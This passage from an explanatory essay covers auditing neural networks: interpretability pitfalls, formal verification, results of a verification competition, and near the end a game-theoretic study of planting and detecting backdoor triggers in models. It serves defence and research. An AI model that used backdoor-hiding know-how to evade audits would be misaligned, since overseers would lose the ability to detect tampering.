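Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that each model has an ideal explanation in the structures it learned, which gives researchers something definite to look for. This answers the worry that explanations are only plausible stories, but it helps less in choosing between the two gate readings of *p* and *q*. The formulas for *p* and *q* match the activations exactly, but they only restate the weights, and a restatement of billions of weights would explain nothing to an auditor. A useful explanation has to simplify, and the auditor must again choose a cut-off to compare "on" and "off" with activations of 0, 1 and 2.

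*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* judges explanations by their usefulness and holds that no single one is correct for every purpose. It adds that a researcher who wants to recover one true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the others. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always rule them out. The two pairs in the enlarged XOR network are equally simple, and simplicity didn't single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments either. When several explanations remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

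An auditor often does not need a unique explanation. If every explanation that fits a credit-scoring model implies that the model would score an applicant differently under a woman's name, the auditor can test that and report it. Differences between the explanations matter more to an engineer who has to repair the model, because an edit to one circuit may leave a duplicate working.

### False alarms and silence

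Suppose a hospital uses a language model to decide how urgently patients need treatment, and forbids it to consider their insurance. An auditor finds a feature labelled "insurance status" and reports a fault. The auditor could be wrong, because the feature may respond only to the word "cover", or the model may represent insurance status but never use it, or use it only for a legitimate purpose such as filling in a billing form. To show a fault, the auditor would have to change the feature and see the urgency rating change, then confirm the effect with pairs of real records that differ only in the patient's insurance.

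False alarms also increase with the number of features. An auditor who examines 30,000 features and wrongly flags 1% of them raises 300 false alarms. Removing the flagged features as a precaution could make the model worse, since some may be useful.

Failing to find an insurance feature doesn't show that the model ignores insurance. The autoencoder may have missed the feature, or spread it over several features with vague labels. The passages used for labelling may have included no insurance records. If the auditor removed parts one at a time, a duplicate could have hidden the effect of each removal, as in the enlarged XOR network. Removing parts two at a time would reveal a single duplicate, but a model with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, and there could be a third copy.

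How much silence is worth depends on how often the tool finds such faults when they exist. Say the auditor thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of the fault, and the tool detects it half the time and never gives a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

The search has nearly halved the risk, but few hospitals would call an 11% chance a clean result.

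The auditor could estimate the detection rate by training copies of the model to take insurance into account and measuring how often the tool detects this. But the experiments with planted behaviours showed that this rate can vary several-fold with the method of planting. If the real fault arose in ordinary training, the true rate could be well below the 50% assumed here.

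## What can analysis of the weights prove about behaviour?

The hospital auditor's search found nothing, but there was still an 11% chance that the model took insurance into account. Testing leaves a similar doubt, because a run of tests without failures only limits how common failures can be. But an auditor who has the weights and a precise requirement can sometimes prove that the network meets it for every input in some range, which researchers call formal verification.

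### A proof that covers every input

The following network has one input and two hidden units:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1)

Suppose *x* can be any number from 0 to 2, and *y* must never exceed 1. No finite set of tests can try every value of *x*, but an auditor can cover them all at once by putting the whole range through the calculation.

If *x* lies between 0 and 2, so does ReLU(*x*). Meanwhile *x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The largest conceivable *y* is therefore 2 − 0 and the smallest is 0 − 1, which gives

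−1 ≤ *y* ≤ 2

This upper bound is true, but it's too loose to prove that *y* stays at or below 1. It combines two outputs that can't occur together. The first unit outputs 2 only when *x* is 2, and the second outputs 0 only when *x* is 1 or less. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this family "can make stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations", although they work well in practice.

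The auditor can fix this by splitting the range at *x* = 1, where the second unit switches on. Up to *x* = 1, the second unit outputs 0, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. Above 1, both units are on, so *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. Together, the two cases prove the requirement. The auditor has to keep the formulas for the units' outputs, because their ranges alone would still allow *y* to reach 2 when *x* is above 1.

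If the requirement is instead that *y* must not exceed 0.9, the same weights are defective for every *x* above 0.9. A verifier (a program that searches for such proofs) would report a counterexample, such as *x* = 0.95.

The weights also help an auditor find failures that tests would probably miss. Three more units could add a spike to the network, so that *y* climbs from 1 to 2 and drops back to 1 as *x* goes from 1.501 to 1.502. A tester who tries every hundredth from 0 to 2 would never see an output above 1. A verifier would find the spike, because it can calculate from the weights and biases exactly where each unit switches on and split the range at those points.

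### Why the cases multiply

Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so verifying a network with *n* of them may require checking up to 2^*n* cases. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10^90. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. But every known method that always finds a counterexample or rules one out takes impossibly long on some networks.

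Verifying a network can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle, because the puzzle can be built into the network. One condition in the puzzle might be "*A* or *B* or not *C*", where each letter is 1 for true or 0 for false. The unit ReLU(*C* − *A* − *B*) outputs 1 if the input breaks this condition, which happens only when *A* and *B* are 0 and *C* is 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. If the network has one such unit for every condition and outputs 1 minus their sum, its output reaches 1 only when the input satisfies every condition. A proof that the output never reaches 1 is then also a proof that the puzzle has no solution. (A few extra units can rule out inputs between 0 and 1.) A fast method for verifying all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that any method can.

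Practical cases are often much easier than the worst case. In the toy network, the first unit is on throughout the range, so it never needs a split. Katz and colleagues designed their program, Reluplex, to put off splitting as long as possible, and found that it could ignore many units. They applied it to 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units. Among other things, they proved that a network would always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft was far enough away.

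### What current verifiers can settle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports how 13 verifiers performed on thousands of problems, each with a network, a requirement and a time limit. Verifiers earned 10 points for a correct verdict and lost 150 for a wrong one. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from the 16 reported the year before in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

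The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It calculates bounds and splits cases much as in the toy example, but its bounds are tighter and it runs on a graphics processor. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two people wrote it in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. The table shows the winner's results on five of the sets.

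| Networks | Weights in each | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision warnings | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers trained for verification | not given | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu requirements, some checks took days and others never finished. Three verifiers have now settled all 186 within 116 seconds each.

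The VGG16 row is weak evidence that size hardly matters, because there were only 18 problems, and some of them changed a single pixel. If the inputs vary little, few units can switch on or off, so the verifier has fewer cases to consider. The vision transformers are closer in design to language models, but they have only two or three layers, use a simpler substitute for one standard component, and classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Their makers deliberately made the problems hard by leaving out those that a basic method could prove, but a language model with 7 billion weights is still about 90,000 times as large as these networks.

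Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this tends to make it less accurate. One of the classifiers in the fourth row labels 57% of its test pictures correctly. The winner could prove for only 35% of the test pictures that the label stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255.

### Whether to believe the verifier

Verifiers are programs too, and they can have bugs. The judges marked 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, as incorrect, and one from the winner. (These counts include claimed violations without a valid counterexample.)

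A false proof is harder to expose than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. The tool ACT came tenth overall in the verification competition, yet it claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. But the problem-setters had removed most pictures with known counterexamples, and warned that the set might not reveal verifiers that claim false proofs. ACT may have made a real advance, but its score isn't enough to show that it did. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

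Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Such a verifier would prove identical bounds for the two units in the earlier rescaling example, even though one unit overflows in float16 when the input is 40. Rounding also caused problems in the competition, where earlier rules let a counterexample slightly exceed the stated limits. One tool could therefore prove a requirement, another could refute it, and both could count as right. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must respect the input limits exactly, and it can't overturn another tool's proof if it violates the output requirement only when a small tolerance is allowed.

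### Requirements that are hard to write as formulas

For image classifiers, the usual requirement is that small changes to the pixels shouldn't change the label. This is easy to state but much weaker than what people want. If the digit reader misreads a closed 4 as a 9, an auditor may be able to prove that it also reads every slightly altered copy as a 9. And no range of pixel values corresponds to "a street with someone in a wheelchair", so an auditor can't use a verifier to prove that the pedestrian detector will detect that person.

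One workaround is to use another network to define the range of inputs. In one set of problems, a generator produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier checks whether a classifier identifies all of them correctly. The winning verifier settled all 72 cases, 64 of them with proofs. But these proofs cover only the slants the generator can produce, which may differ from those in real handwriting.

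Researchers have tried this with language, using the sentence filters. Some of these small networks detect people asking whether they are talking to a machine, and others detect certain medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 30-dimensional space. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, found the smallest box that contained all their points, and required the filter to classify every point in the box the same way.

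A box drawn around a sentence's rewordings is a poor approximation of the sentence's meaning. Suppose each sentence were represented by only two numbers, and two rewordings were at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The box would also contain (0, 1), which might represent a sentence with a different meaning, or no sentence at all. Some of the 662 counterexamples may therefore be false alarms. A rewording that nobody generated could also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

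People can state some requirements for a language model precisely, for example that it must never output a particular password, but nobody has yet written a formula for honesty, flattery or dangerous medical advice. A developer could train a second model to classify outputs as honest or dishonest, and try to prove that it never classifies the first model's outputs as dishonest. That proof would not establish that the outputs are honest, because the second model could misclassify them.

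### When can a defender recognise a trigger?

If the worry is that someone has tampered with a model, the untampered model can serve as the specification. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this case as a game between an attacker and a defender. It concerns functions that answer 0 or 1, and goes as follows:

1. The attacker picks a function *f* from an agreed class and decides how likely each input is.
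2. Chance picks one input, *x*\*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker picks an altered function *f*\* from the same class. It must give the opposite answer on *x*\*, but may differ from *f* on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and has to say which.

The defender can read the whole function but doesn't know what the original was. The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the cases with and without a backdoor look exactly alike.

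The defender's chances depend on how varied the class of functions is. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, all equally likely, and every function in the class answers 1 from some threshold upwards and 0 below it. The original threshold is 50 and the trigger is 80. To change the answer for 80, the attacker has to raise the threshold to 81, which also changes the answers for 50 through 79, or 31% of inputs in total. If *ε* is 1%, the attacker can succeed only when the trigger is 49 or 50.

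If the class instead contains every possible function, the attacker can change the answer for 80 alone. The defender can't detect this, because no pattern of answers is more suspicious than any other.

Christiano and colleagues measure this variety by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. It is 1 for the threshold functions, because no threshold can give 1 for a smaller number and 0 for a larger one. For the class of all functions it is 100. With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly

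1 − constant × VC dimension × *ε*

and never less than ½, since the defender can always guess. The winning method is to take a random sample of inputs with the given function's answers, use them to learn what a typical function in the class would answer on the suspect input, and repeat this with new samples. If most of these predictions disagree with the given function, the defender reports a trigger.

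This method can take far too long, but a fast defence exists whenever there is a fast way to learn the class. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, however, some alterations are undetectable by any feasible inspection of the weights. A defender with unlimited time would do far better. A function that takes a million bits to describe belongs to a class with a VC dimension of at most a million. If the alteration affects one input in 2^100, the product of the VC dimension and *ε* is below 10^−24, so such a defender would almost always win.

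For some classes, reading the structure is much faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, and each series ends in an answer, called a leaf. If the inputs are random strings of bits, a leaf reached after *d* tests receives a fraction 1/2^*d* of them. The defender counts the tests applied to the suspect input and reports a trigger if there are too many.

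To see why this works, suppose the original tree has 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change at most one answer in 2^40. If the trigger's leaves in the original and altered trees are *d*₁ and *d*₂ questions deep, at least 1/2^(*d*₁+*d*₂) of all inputs share both leaves with the trigger. All of these inputs get a changed answer, so *d*₁ + *d*₂ must be at least 40, and at least one of the two leaves must be 20 or more questions deep. The deep leaf is almost always in the altered tree, because at most 1,000/2^20 of all inputs, or about 0.1%, reach leaves that deep in the original.

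Here an odd internal structure does reveal tampering, and the defender doesn't need to be told what the tree is for. But any departure from *f* counts as a fault in this game, even if *f* was a bad function to begin with.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to trained language models. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a fast defence exists even for some fairly simple circuits. Their negative result concerns an attacker who is trying to hide a change, so it doesn't imply that faults from ordinary training are equally well hidden. Weights with such faults may still look normal, as they did when two outputs were swapped.

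### How far could guarantees go?

Some researchers hope to make proof central to AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that developers should have to show that their systems are safe once those systems pass some level of risk or capability, by standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure. It also argues that research could plausibly make such guarantees feasible, and that systems with guarantees could compete with other systems.

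A guarantee against harm requires both a limit on a network's outputs and a mathematical description of what those outputs do in the world. In a small example from the competition, a network controls a drone with four rotors, and the verifier has to prove that the flight stays stable. The winner settled all 80 problems, 68 of them with proofs. However, the drone in these problems is a small network trained to imitate the real physics, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate. A similar guarantee for a chatbot would require a model of how people react to advice, which is far beyond anything in the competition.

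Better verifiers or faster computers might settle the 77 vision-transformer problems that the winner left open, but people would still have to write a formula for honest advice. Even when a formula is precise, a complete proof covers only the behaviour the formula specifies. For example, an auditor might prove that a collision-warning network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and approaching, but the network could still recommend turning the wrong way.

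These are strong objections to expecting a guarantee for a whole general-purpose model soon, but they have less force against a guarantee that covers something smaller. For example, a language model could write a conventional program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, and a simple checker could confirm the proof without anyone trusting the model's weights. People have already used machine-checked proofs to verify compilers and the cores of operating systems. According to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), the main obstacle to wider use is the effort of writing the specifications. Language models may reduce that effort, although someone still has to judge whether a specification matches what people intended.

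Another option is to put a small verified part after a large unverified one. The toy network could be the verified part, because it passes on any value from 0 to 1 and outputs 1 for anything larger. Suppose a large network that nobody can verify sets the dose for an insulin pump. If the maker sends the large network's output through the toy network, with 1 standing for the largest dose the pump may give, the pump will never receive an instruction to exceed that dose. But the pump could still give the maximum to a patient who needs no insulin.
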